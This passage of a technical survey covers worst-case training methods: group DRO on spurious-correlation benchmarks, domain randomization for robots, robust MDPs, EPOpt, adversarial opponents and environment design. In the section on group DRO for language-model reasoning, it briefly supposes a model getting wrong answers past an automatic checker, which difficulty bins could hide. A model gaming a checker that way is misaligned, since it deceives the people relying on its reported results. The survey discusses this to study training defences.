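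Sagawa and colleagues found that an older version, which trained only on whichever group was currently worst, was unstable in some settings. Their algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. For convex losses, they proved that the gap between its worst-case loss and the lowest possible one shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, but the losses of neural networks aren't convex. The algorithm uses the group labels only to set the weights. The network doesn't receive the labels as input, though a photograph's background is still part of its input.

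### Birds, hair colour and negations

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets, each with a known incidental feature. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, usually the one that matched the bird's habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model has to tell whether someone is blond, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often used words like "never".

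The table gives the average accuracy on test examples, followed by the *worst-group accuracy*, both in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Plain group DRO | Group DRO with a strong weight penalty | Group DRO stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 | 96.6 / 84.6 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 93.5 / 86.7 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 | no benefit | 81.4 / 77.7 |

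In Sagawa and colleagues' results, plain group DRO beat ordinary training by 17 points on Waterbirds, although they describe it as no better. Their description is right for CelebA and nearly right for MultiNLI. The larger gains came from combining group DRO with strong *regularization*, which means anything that stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They either penalized large weights, at up to 10,000 times the usual strength, or stopped training early. This lowered average accuracy by one to four points.

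Regularization alone doesn't explain the gains. With the same strong penalty, ordinary training classified only 21.3% of the worst group correctly on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA, both lower than without the penalty. When a network can't fit every example, minimizing the average loss favors common groups at the expense of rare ones.

### When the training score is already perfect

Plain group DRO gives disappointing results because large networks can fit every training example. With standard settings, the networks reached at least 99% training accuracy on the worst group in all three datasets, so the losses were close to zero in every group. The factor $e^{\eta\ell}$ is then close to 1 for every group, so the weights stop changing, and reweighting losses this small would make almost no difference anyway. Such a network is already optimal on its training data, in both the average and the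 worst case. It has presumably memorized the 56 waterbirds on land, and it fails on new ones.

Even with regularization, accuracy drops more from training to test for small groups than for large ones. In one Waterbirds model, it dropped 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune, so that training gives more weight to small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

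Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) followed up with *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, which examined the effect of model size. *Overparameterization* means making a model larger than it needs to be to fit its training data perfectly. They used a simpler method than group DRO, giving each group a fixed weight to compensate for its size, and trained increasingly large models. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Wider networks had a lower average error, but their worst-group error rose to more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit all the training data did better than 42.4%.

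They suggest that training favours whichever solution requires less memorization. A network can classify photographs by the background and memorize the few birds that appear against an unusual one. It can also classify by the bird, which is harder to recognize, and memorize all the photographs where the bird is unclear. If the exceptions are rare and the background is easy to read, the first solution requires memorizing fewer examples. In simulations, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones when the researchers made the groups equally large or replaced the incidental feature with noise.

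They made this precise for a linear classifier that has one reliable feature, one incidental feature and many noise features that it can use to memorize individual examples. Of all the classifiers that fit the data with some margin, training leads to the one with the smallest squared weights, up to scale. For suitable constants $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\gamma_3$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2$, the two strategies need

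$$\|w_{\text{incidental}}\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|w_{\text{reliable}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $n_{\min}$ the number that contradict the incidental feature. When $n_{\min}$ is a tiny part of $n$, the incidental feature is cheaper. The group weights don't appear in either expression, because in this setting training ends at the same classifier whatever the weights are. If at most one example in 2,001 contradicts the incidental feature, and some conditions on the noise hold, a large enough model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong.

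Removing data worked better than reweighting it. The researchers randomly removed images until every group was the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on the remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained on all the data with reweighting had about the same average error but a worst-group error of 25.6%. Unlike reweighting, removing images changes how much the network has to memorize under each solution.

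The same thing could happen to an agent that has memorized the few training levels where the coin is somewhere else. It would score perfectly in every training level, so a worst-case objective would not correct its behavior.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Group DRO requires someone to suspect a particular incidental feature and label every training example for it. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, tried to infer the important examples from a model's mistakes. They trained a first model briefly, so that it learned the easy incidental feature but couldn't yet memorize the exceptions. They then trained a second model, giving much more weight to the examples the first got wrong.

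The next table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. It includes CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic online comments and the incidental feature is the mention of demographic groups. Ordinary training does better here than in the earlier table on all three datasets the tables share, probably in part because Liu and colleagues tuned every method for worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Training group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
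|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Conditional value at risk | No | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Training twice closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. The first model's mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Conditional value at risk also concentrates on examples with high losses, but it reselects them at every step. On Waterbirds, the selection kept changing and at times included only about a fifth of the worst group. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in their own method when they updated the list of mistakes too often. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when they updated it every 10 passes through the data, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50.

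The method still needs some group labels to tune its settings on a validation set. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6%, below the result for ordinary training in the table. The labelled set can be small, since 119 images were enough for Waterbirds, but someone has to know which feature to label.

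More recent methods try to work without group labels. In a comparison in *SAGE* (2026), one of them, DISC, reached 88.7% on the worst group of Waterbirds, close to group DRO's 89.9%. According to Jo and colleagues, though, DISC relies on a bank of concepts that might be incidental features, so someone must already have thought of the right concept. Other methods in their survey cluster the network's internal representations, or look for a division of the data that makes its relationships as unstable as possible. If groups are available but don't quite match the incidental feature, a variant of group DRO described in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) also varies the weights of examples within each group.

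Methods that start from a first model's mistakes can find a feature that nobody named, which matters for exploits that nobody has foreseen. But the feature has to fail somewhere in the training data. An exploit that works on every training example causes no mistakes, so the first model would have none to pass on to the second.

### Whether simple balancing would do

A simpler way to use group labels is to give small groups more weight and keep the weights fixed. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO in their 2019 study. Fixed weights came fairly close in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4% for group DRO) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI, they reached 64.8%, worse than ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. A group's size is a poor guide to its difficulty on MultiNLI, and the network trained with fixed weights overemphasized the rare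 group at the expense of the others.

Fixed weights may also not be enough for a theoretical reason. If a policy can randomize, some set of weights always makes the maximin policy the best on average, but this is not guaranteed for a single neural network. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two data points, where one model has a loss of at most 0.6 on both. Under any fixed weights, some other model has a lower weighted average loss, even though its loss on one point is 1.0.

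Other simple methods have held up better. *Deep feature reweighting* trains a network normally, then refits only its last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. In the comparison in *SAGE*, its worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 88.9% for group DRO. This suggests that ordinary training often learns the reliable feature but the last layer gives it too little weight. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone works about as well as group DRO on CivilComments.

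These methods face a harder test in environments that were not part of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to test this, using benchmarks in which a model learns from several kinds of data, such as photographs and drawings, and is then tested on a kind it has never seen. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists it among several independent comparisons, some of which found that ordinary training matched or beat the specialized methods. This doesn't contradict the results on Waterbirds, where the test images come from the same four groups as the training images. Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of those groups, and there is no theoretical reason to expect it to do more.

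### Small groups and shifting groups

The guarantee is weaker still when a group has few examples, because 56 photographs don't represent all waterbirds on land. Jo and colleagues address this by letting the adversary change the groups themselves as well as their proportions:

$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{\sum_g q_gQ_g:\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}\ \text{for every group } g\Big\}$$

Here $W_\infty$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that limits how far any example can move, and $\epsilon$ sets the overall limit. Examples keep their labels, and those in smaller groups can move further. Jo and colleagues measure movement in the network's last hidden layer, where a short distance should correspond to a modest change in meaning rather than a few altered pixels.

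They also built new tests in which the minority group differs between training and testing, in some cases just by dividing the existing images differently. Leading methods failed badly on these tests, while their own method still did well. High worst-group accuracy on the standard benchmarks may therefore depend partly on the test minority closely resembling the training minority.

Delzer and Bender made the conditions harder in another way. For four of their five image tasks, they used only 1,000 images for training and validation together, and each minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. Instead of training from scratch, they applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the incidental feature. Worst-group accuracy improved in eight of nine cases, but by very different amounts:

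| Task and incidental feature | Before | After group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue, hospital's colour tint (one minority group) | 42.1% | 75.6% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital's colour tint (two minority groups) | 9.2% | 53.9% |
| Blond hair, gender (two minority groups) | 38.2% | 39.4% |
| Smiling, watermark (two minority groups) | 7.3% | 4.8% |

With two validation images per minority group, even choosing the best version of a model was hard. Delzer and Bender also repeated the experiment with automatically generated group labels, which contained errors, and sometimes got better results than with the correct labels. They take this as a sign that selecting models on so few images is unreliable.

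*Counterfactual knowledge distillation*, the method that did best overall in their study, creates new examples by using an image generator to alter each picture just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If the generator only made the watermark more visible and the person still isn't smiling, the picture goes into the training data with its old label. This produces the examples that were missing from the minority groups, so the method can work even when a group is empty and group DRO has nothing to reweight. It had the highest accuracy averaged over groups in six of the nine cases, although it lowered worst-group accuracy on one of the tumour tasks. There is reason for caution because Bender helped develop the method, and because the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which people facing an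 unknown incidental feature wouldn't have.

### Group DRO for language-model reasoning

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (January 2026), Panaganti, Liang and colleagues applied group DRO to language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. They started from *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a standard method in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training reinforces those that score above the average for that problem. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

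The groups are levels of difficulty, which the algorithm works out during training. For each problem, it tracks how often at least one of eight answers was correct in recent attempts, and it sorts the problems into ten bins accordingly. It keeps a running average $S_b$ of the training loss in each bin $b$ and multiplies the updates from that bin by

$$\omega_b=e^{\eta S_b},$$

up to a maximum. This is close to the weight update in ordinary group DRO, except that problems change groups as the model improves. A second method leaves the weights alone and varies the number of answers per problem, with more for bins where the learning signal is noisy and an unchanged average of four. Their analysis suggests making the number proportional to the square root of the signal's variance in each bin.

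Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on about 14,100 problems. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was correct on the test benchmarks, using each run's best checkpoint.

| Model size (parameters) | Standard GRPO | Reweighted problems | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74% | 55.68% | 56.14% |
| 4 billion | 56.31% | 63.70% | 62.27% |
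| 8 billion | 62.04% | 67.60% | 67.75% |

These are relative gains of about 9% to 13%. In a smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark, reweighting also raised single-answer accuracy in the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%.

Early in training, the weights favoured bins with a higher success rate than the typical problem, so the model practised most on problems it could already solve some of the time, rather than those it failed most often. This may be because GRPO reinforces answers that score above the average for their problem, so it has nothing to reinforce when every answer is wrong.

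The results show better accuracy but provide little evidence about exploits. Panaganti and colleagues did not systematically test their models under distribution shift, and they leave open whether the reweighted training overfits to quirks of the dataset. Difficulty bins could even make an exploit harder to detect. If a model found a way to get wrong answers past the automatic checker, the affected problems would count as solved and move into the easy bins, alongside problems it had really solved. For training to discourage the exploit, the groups would have to separate problems where it works from problems where it fails.

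## Domain randomization and worst-case dynamics

Group DRO reweights existing examples, but robotics researchers often train in a simulator, where they can create as many environments as they like by changing its settings. *Domain randomization* chooses those settings at random, so a policy never trains for long in any one version of the simulator.

Reinforcement learning for robots needs simulators because it takes millions of attempts, far more than a physical machine can make. But a simulator only approximates the machine. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy for a robot hand whose tendons pull its fingers, whereas their simulator turned the joints directly. A policy can come to depend on such details of the simulator. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) remark in *EPOpt* that deep networks are very good at exploiting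 any regularity in a simulator. The exploit may be as simple as a grip that works at only one level of friction.

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Build a simulator and roughly match it to measurements of the real machine.
2. Choose which parameters to vary, such as friction, mass, motor delay, lighting and surface texture, and give each a range.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter.
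4. Train the policy to increase its average return over these episodes.
5. Run it on the real machine without further training.

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces domain randomization to work from 1995 that added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors. Recent methods mostly vary the simulator's parameters instead.

### What the average overlooks

Step 4 uses the average return, so an exploit loses little return if it fails only in rare samples, as in the earlier coin example. Suppose a simulator draws friction evenly between 0.7 and 1.3 times its measured value. A quick grip that drops the object only when friction is below 0.75 times that value fails in one episode out of twelve. Training still favours the quick grip if it earns 10% more than a careful grip in the other eleven.

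Drawing each parameter independently makes some failures even rarer. If an exploit fails only when three parameters are all in the lowest tenth of their ranges, it fails in one episode in a thousand.

Training on the average over environments works much better when the exploit fails in almost every sample. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. They trained only on simulated images, with random lights, camera positions and up to ten other objects. Every surface had a random plain colour, gradient or checker pattern, with no attempt at realism. Because the target's colour kept changing, a network had to recognize it by shape and size instead.

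On 480 real photographs of eight kinds of objects, the networks were accurate to about 1.5 cm. Their error in simulation was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so they still depended somewhat on the simulator. A robot using two of the best networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, often from a cluttered table.

Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the randomization and found that, as with the coin in CoinRun, it mattered which feature varied. Without other objects in the training images, the average error on cluttered photographs rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Accuracy also fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 texture patterns, while adding random noise to the images made almost no difference.

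### A robot hand and ranges that widen themselves

Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI applied domain randomization to movement as well as vision. Their policy had to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand through a series of requested orientations. In simulation, they multiplied masses by 0.5 to 1.5, surface friction by 0.7 to 1.3 and joint damping by 0.3 to 3, and added delays, small random forces and sensor noise. They also withheld the hand's touch sensors from the policy because the simulator could not reproduce their readings well. On the real hand, the policy reached a median of 13 orientations in a row.

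That result was fragile. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, ran the same policy again after OpenAI had modified the hand and its surroundings, and the median fell to 2. They then replaced the hand-picked ranges with *automatic domain randomization*, which works as follows:

1. Start with a single simulator, calibrated to the real hand.
2. From time to time, set one randomly chosen parameter to the upper or lower end of its current range, draw the others as usual, and record how well the policy does.
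3. Once there are enough results for that end of the range, average them.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, move that end outward. If it is below a low threshold, move it inward.

The table shows how many orientations in a row each policy reached, up to 50. The simulation tests used the hand-picked ranges, and each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

| Ranges | Training time | Mean in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
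|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, larger and longer run | Not given | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The two policies that trained for 13.8 days scored similarly in simulation, but one did about five times as well as the other on the real hand. The weaker policy therefore depended heavily on the simulator, despite its good average over the hand-picked ranges.

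Akkaya and colleagues later trained a policy to manipulate a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy carried them out. With sensors inside the cube measuring how its faces were turned, the best policy completed a full scramble in two of ten trials and at least half of the scramble in six. With cameras alone, it completed no full scrambles and got halfway in two trials.

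Policies also learned faster when the ranges widened gradually than when they started wide, and wider starting ranges slowed learning more. But automatic domain randomization is in one respect the opposite of worst-case training, because the algorithm shrinks a range if the policy does badly at its edge, and the difficult environments return only if the policy improves.

### Policies that infer the parameters as they act

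A policy with memory can work out which simulator it is in and adapt, whereas one without memory has to respond to a given observation the same way in every simulator. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their policy memory so that it could adapt, since the first few movements can reveal how heavy an object is or how fast a finger moves.

Sometimes no fixed response is good enough. Take a system whose position $x$ changes according to

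$$x_{t+1}=2x_t+bu_t,$$

where $u$ is the control and $b$ is either 1 or −1, as if someone may have wired the motor backwards. The position doubles at every step unless the control counteracts it. A fixed rule $u_t=-kx_t$ keeps the system stable only if $|2-bk|<1$. For $b=1$, this requires $k$ to be between 1 and 3, and for $b=-1$, between −3 and −1. No $k$ satisfies both, but a policy with memory can push once, see which way the system moved and then choose the right sign. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) studies larger collections of linear systems that a controller can stabilize only if it uses past observations.

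Akkaya and colleagues tested whether their policies inferred the parameters. They trained a separate small network to read a policy's memory and predict whether a parameter was above or below its average. The policy had not been trained to store the cube's size or mass. The predictions were hardly better than chance at the start of an episode, but within about ten simulated seconds they were more than 80% accurate for size and only 50% to 60% accurate for mass.

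The policy's behaviour changed too. In 10,000 simulated trials, its later flips of the cube took about 4 seconds each, and its first took about 1.6 seconds longer. The cube's random starting position caused some of this delay. But the policy also slowed down when the researchers erased its memory after the tenth flip, then sped up again. When they disabled a joint partway through, it failed more often at first and then partly recovered.

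This ability helps a policy cope with unfamiliar physics, but it also weakens domain randomization as a defence against exploits. A policy that can identify its simulator can limit an exploit to the simulators where it works, like the earlier policy that reversed the incidental feature only in environment C.

### When averaging is enough

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, derived a guarantee on how well a policy trained with domain randomization performs on the real machine. They assume that one of $M$ equally likely simulators matches the machine exactly, and that training finds the policy with memory that has the highest average return across the simulators. They measure the gap between simulation and reality by the policy's regret on the real machine.

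The central step of the proof is short. Suppose there is some policy whose regret is at most $C$ in every simulator. The trained policy has the highest average return, and therefore the lowest average regret, which can't be more than $C$. Regret is never negative, so the trained policy's regret in any single simulator is at most $MC$. By the same reasoning, if training draws a simulator with probability $\lambda$, the limit there is

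$$\text{regret}\le\frac{C}{\lambda}.$$

For a simulator that makes up 1% of training, the guarantee is only that regret is at most $100C$. A policy chosen by minimax regret would have a regret of at most $C$ in every simulator.

To find a suitable $C$, Chen and colleagues constructed a policy that learns about its simulator as it acts. For an episode of $H$ steps, this limits the gap to the order of

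$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)},$$

where $D$ limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The total loss grows roughly with the square root of $H$, so the loss per step shrinks in longer episodes. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the total grows only with a power of $\log H$. Without memory, a policy can't in general achieve a shrinking loss per step.

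The guarantee requires that the robot be able to recover from mistakes. If an early action can leave it permanently stuck, as when a hand drops its block, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$. With infinitely many simulators, the policy's return must also change gradually near the real machine's settings, and training must sample those settings often enough. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that the known guarantees also assume a finite set of actions, while most robots can vary their movements continuously.

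### Wide ranges and cautious robots

*FADA* (2026) reports that domain randomization is now standard for humanoid robots, but that wide ranges often make a policy too conservative for the particular robot it has to control. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes the same trade-off. Narrow ranges may leave out the real robot, while very wide ones can make the task too hard to learn or the policy unstable. One remedy is to widen the ranges gradually.

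*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared how closely a humanoid followed a commanded forward speed with three sets of randomization ranges. The typical error was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. The ranges hardly affected sideways speed or turning. The researchers had already adjusted the intermediate ranges for this robot, so the result doesn't show that other robots would need the same ones.

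Current projects vary much more than friction and mass. For a sprinting humanoid, *Push the Limit* (2026) mixed rough, wavy and sloping ground, and gave the simulated robot a sudden push every 5 to 10 seconds, changing its horizontal velocity by up to 1 metre per second in each direction.

Researchers still discover some of the necessary variation only when a real robot behaves badly. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports that a Unitree G1 humanoid moved its ankles too stiffly when it first ran the final policy. The researchers then added rougher terrain for the second half of training, so that the policy could first learn the intended style of movement on flat ground. Stiff ankles are easy to see, but an exploit that looks like competent behaviour might not prompt anyone to add the missing variation.

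### Robust Markov decision processes

Worst-case methods for sequential decisions start from a *Markov decision process*, which describes an environment by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities say how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the designer knows only that they belong to an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, and looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst of them:

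$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that this problem is strongly NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient method that solves every case.

The usual simplification is *rectangularity*. In its strictest form, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and action, and no choice restricts another. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) credits this approach to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui. With it, the value of a state under the best policy satisfies a robust version of the *Bellman equation*, which *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation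 Metrics* (2026) gives in essentially this form:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\Big].$$

To solve a robust Markov decision process, an algorithm starts with a guess for every state's value. In each round, it finds the transition probabilities that give each action the lowest expected future value, then updates each state's value using the action that does best under those probabilities. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the values converge. If the uncertainty set is convex as well as rectangular, the solution time is polynomial in the size of the problem, as *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains.

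Rectangularity can make the worst case too pessimistic. A small example from Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, with added numbers, illustrates this. A policy repeatedly chooses between two buttons. The first leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$; otherwise they lead to a bad state. Suppose $p$ is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Choosing a button by coin toss reaches the good state half the time, because

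$$\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12.$$

Under strict rectangularity, the adversary can ignore that both buttons depend on the same $p$ and give each a probability of 0.2, so the best guarantee falls from 50% to 20%. A milder version, *s-rectangularity*, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but not for each action, which restores the 50% guarantee here.

A physical parameter also usually affects the dynamics in many states at once. A robot's floor may have the same unknown friction everywhere, but even the milder version of the worst case could make it slippery where the robot needs to stop and sticky where it needs to slide. A policy trained for such a floor will be more cautious than the real uncertainty requires.

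### Training on the worst tenth

Checking every state is impractical for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Rajeswaran and colleagues proposed *EPOpt*, which approximates the worst case by sampling. In their experiments, each round of training drew 240 simulators and ran the policy once in each. The algorithm then updated the policy using only the fraction $\epsilon$ of runs with the lowest returns. Setting $\epsilon$ to 1 gives ordinary domain randomization, and smaller values come closer to maximin return. The objective is a version of conditional value at risk.

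They tested it on a simulated one-legged hopper, varying its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The table summarizes the returns over a grid of test settings. A return above about 2,500 roughly means the hopper kept moving without falling.

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average settings | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
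| Domain randomization ($\epsilon=1$) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| EPOpt, $\epsilon=0.2$ | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| EPOpt, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| EPOpt, $\epsilon=0.05$ | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Compared with domain randomization, training on the worst tenth more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by only 5%. Training on the worst twentieth lowered the mean further and barely improved the 5th percentile. Even with the best settings, the hopper probably fell in some tests.

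Small values of $\epsilon$ also made learning unstable when used from the start. Training then mostly discouraged bad runs, and the policy had too few good ones to learn from. The researchers therefore used all the runs for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100.

In another test, every training simulator had the same torso mass while the other three parameters varied. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, perhaps because changing the mass affects the hopper's movement in ways similar to changing the other parameters. The range was narrower than when mass also varied during training.

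The earlier coin example shows how much $\epsilon$ could matter for exploits. If the coin is away from the end in a share $q$ of levels, and $q$ is less than $\epsilon$, the policy that always runs right has an average over its worst share $\epsilon$ of

$$10\Big(1-\frac q\epsilon\Big).$$

The coin-seeker scores 9.8 in every level, so it wins when $q$ exceeds 2% of $\epsilon$. The coin must therefore move in more than 2% of levels for the coin-seeker to win under ordinary averaging, but in only more than 0.2% when training on the worst tenth. At 0.2%, though, a moved coin would appear in a batch of 240 levels only about once every two rounds. EPOpt gives rare failures more weight once it samples them, but it doesn't search for them.

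### An opponent that pushes

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second policy to search for worst-case dynamics. They argued that nobody can list every way a simulator differs from reality, but that many differences act like extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a force against the direction of movement. The second policy therefore applied forces to chosen parts of a simulated robot, and its reward was the negative of the robot's reward.

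Training alternates between the robot's policy and the opponent, with one held fixed while the other learns. In the hopper task, the opponent learned to push against the hopper's forward motion while it was in the air and to counteract gravity when its foot touched the ground, which reduced the foot's grip.

Compared with ordinary training, the best policy's return without any opponent rose from 5,093 to 5,444 for a two-legged "half-cheetah" and from 5,418 to 5,854 for a walker. It fell by about 1% for the hopper and for a swimming robot. The policies also coped better with changes to torso mass or friction, which had stayed fixed in training. All tests were in simulation.

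The maximum force determines how pessimistic the training is. With no force, the training is ordinary reinforcement learning. Very strong forces made learning unstable, and a strong enough opponent can make any task impossible. The kind of force also matters. Pushing a robot's feet might break an exploit that depends on friction, but it would not reveal that a policy is heading for the wall instead of the coin.

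*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes further problems. A robot can learn to brace against its opponent's usual push, an incidental feature of training, and then become unstable when the push is gone. Policies trained against a single opponent were also vulnerable to new ones. Training against a population of opponents helped prevent this.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that training can fail to converge even for simple linear systems. One reason, according to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), is that the opponent may learn faster than the robot's policy and overwhelm it. Some researchers have added stability conditions from control theory, which require more tuning and computation. Others let the opponent alter only the robot's actions, which limits the damage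 it can do but poorly represents lasting differences in physics.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) changes the goal of the opponent that creates the training environments. An opponent that gains exactly what the agent loses does best when the task is impossible, which can produce overly cautious policies. The paper's opponent has a goal that is not exactly opposed to the agent's, and it creates environments that are difficult but still solvable. In the paper's tests on robot control and highway merging, training was more stable and the policies were more robust.

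## Adversarial environment design

In *adversarial environment design*, usually called *unsupervised environment design* in the literature, a policy trains in environments set by an opponent called the *designer*. People specify a family of environments with free parameters, such as the positions of a maze's walls, start and goal. The designer sets these parameters and changes its choices as the policy learns. It can therefore search for the rare environments where the policy fails, which domain randomization finds only by chance, but it can vary only the parameters people have specified. The designer could easily make the task impossible, for instance by walling off the maze's goal, so the method aims to prevent this.

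### Why designers maximize regret

Suppose an agent that reaches the goal of a maze earns 1 minus the fraction of the time limit it used, and an agent that doesn't reach it earns 0. A half-trained policy might have these returns in three mazes:

| Maze | Best possible return | Policy's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Goal behind two corners | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

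A designer that minimizes the policy's return picks the walled-off maze. Every action there gives a return of 0, so the policy learns nothing and the designer can keep choosing that maze forever. A designer that maximizes regret picks the maze with two corners. Once the policy's return there reaches 0.75, its regret is down to 0.05, and the designer has to find another maze where regret is higher.

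Selecting for the highest minimum return can also favour the wrong policy when training is over. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two environments. One policy earns 0 in both, and another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin return selects the policy that earns 0, because its minimum is higher than −1. That policy has a regret of 100 in the first environment, while the other policy's largest regret is 1.

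They also proved a more general result for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. Let $C$ be the gap between the worst success and the best failure, and suppose that returns vary by less than $C$ among successes and by less than $C$ among failures. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, its regret is below $C$ everywhere. A policy that fails in even one solvable environment has a regret of at least $C$ there. Minimax regret therefore selects only policies that succeed wherever possible. If missing a reachable coin counts as failure, this rules out any policy that does so in even one level of the set. Maximizing the average return doesn't guarantee this, since it would select a policy that averages 80 but sometimes fails over one that succeeds everywhere with a return of 75.

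The same reasoning applies to prediction. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, replaced the worst-case loss of distributionally robust optimization with the worst-case regret:

$$\min_h\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\Big[R_Q(h)-\min_{h'}R_Q(h')\Big],$$

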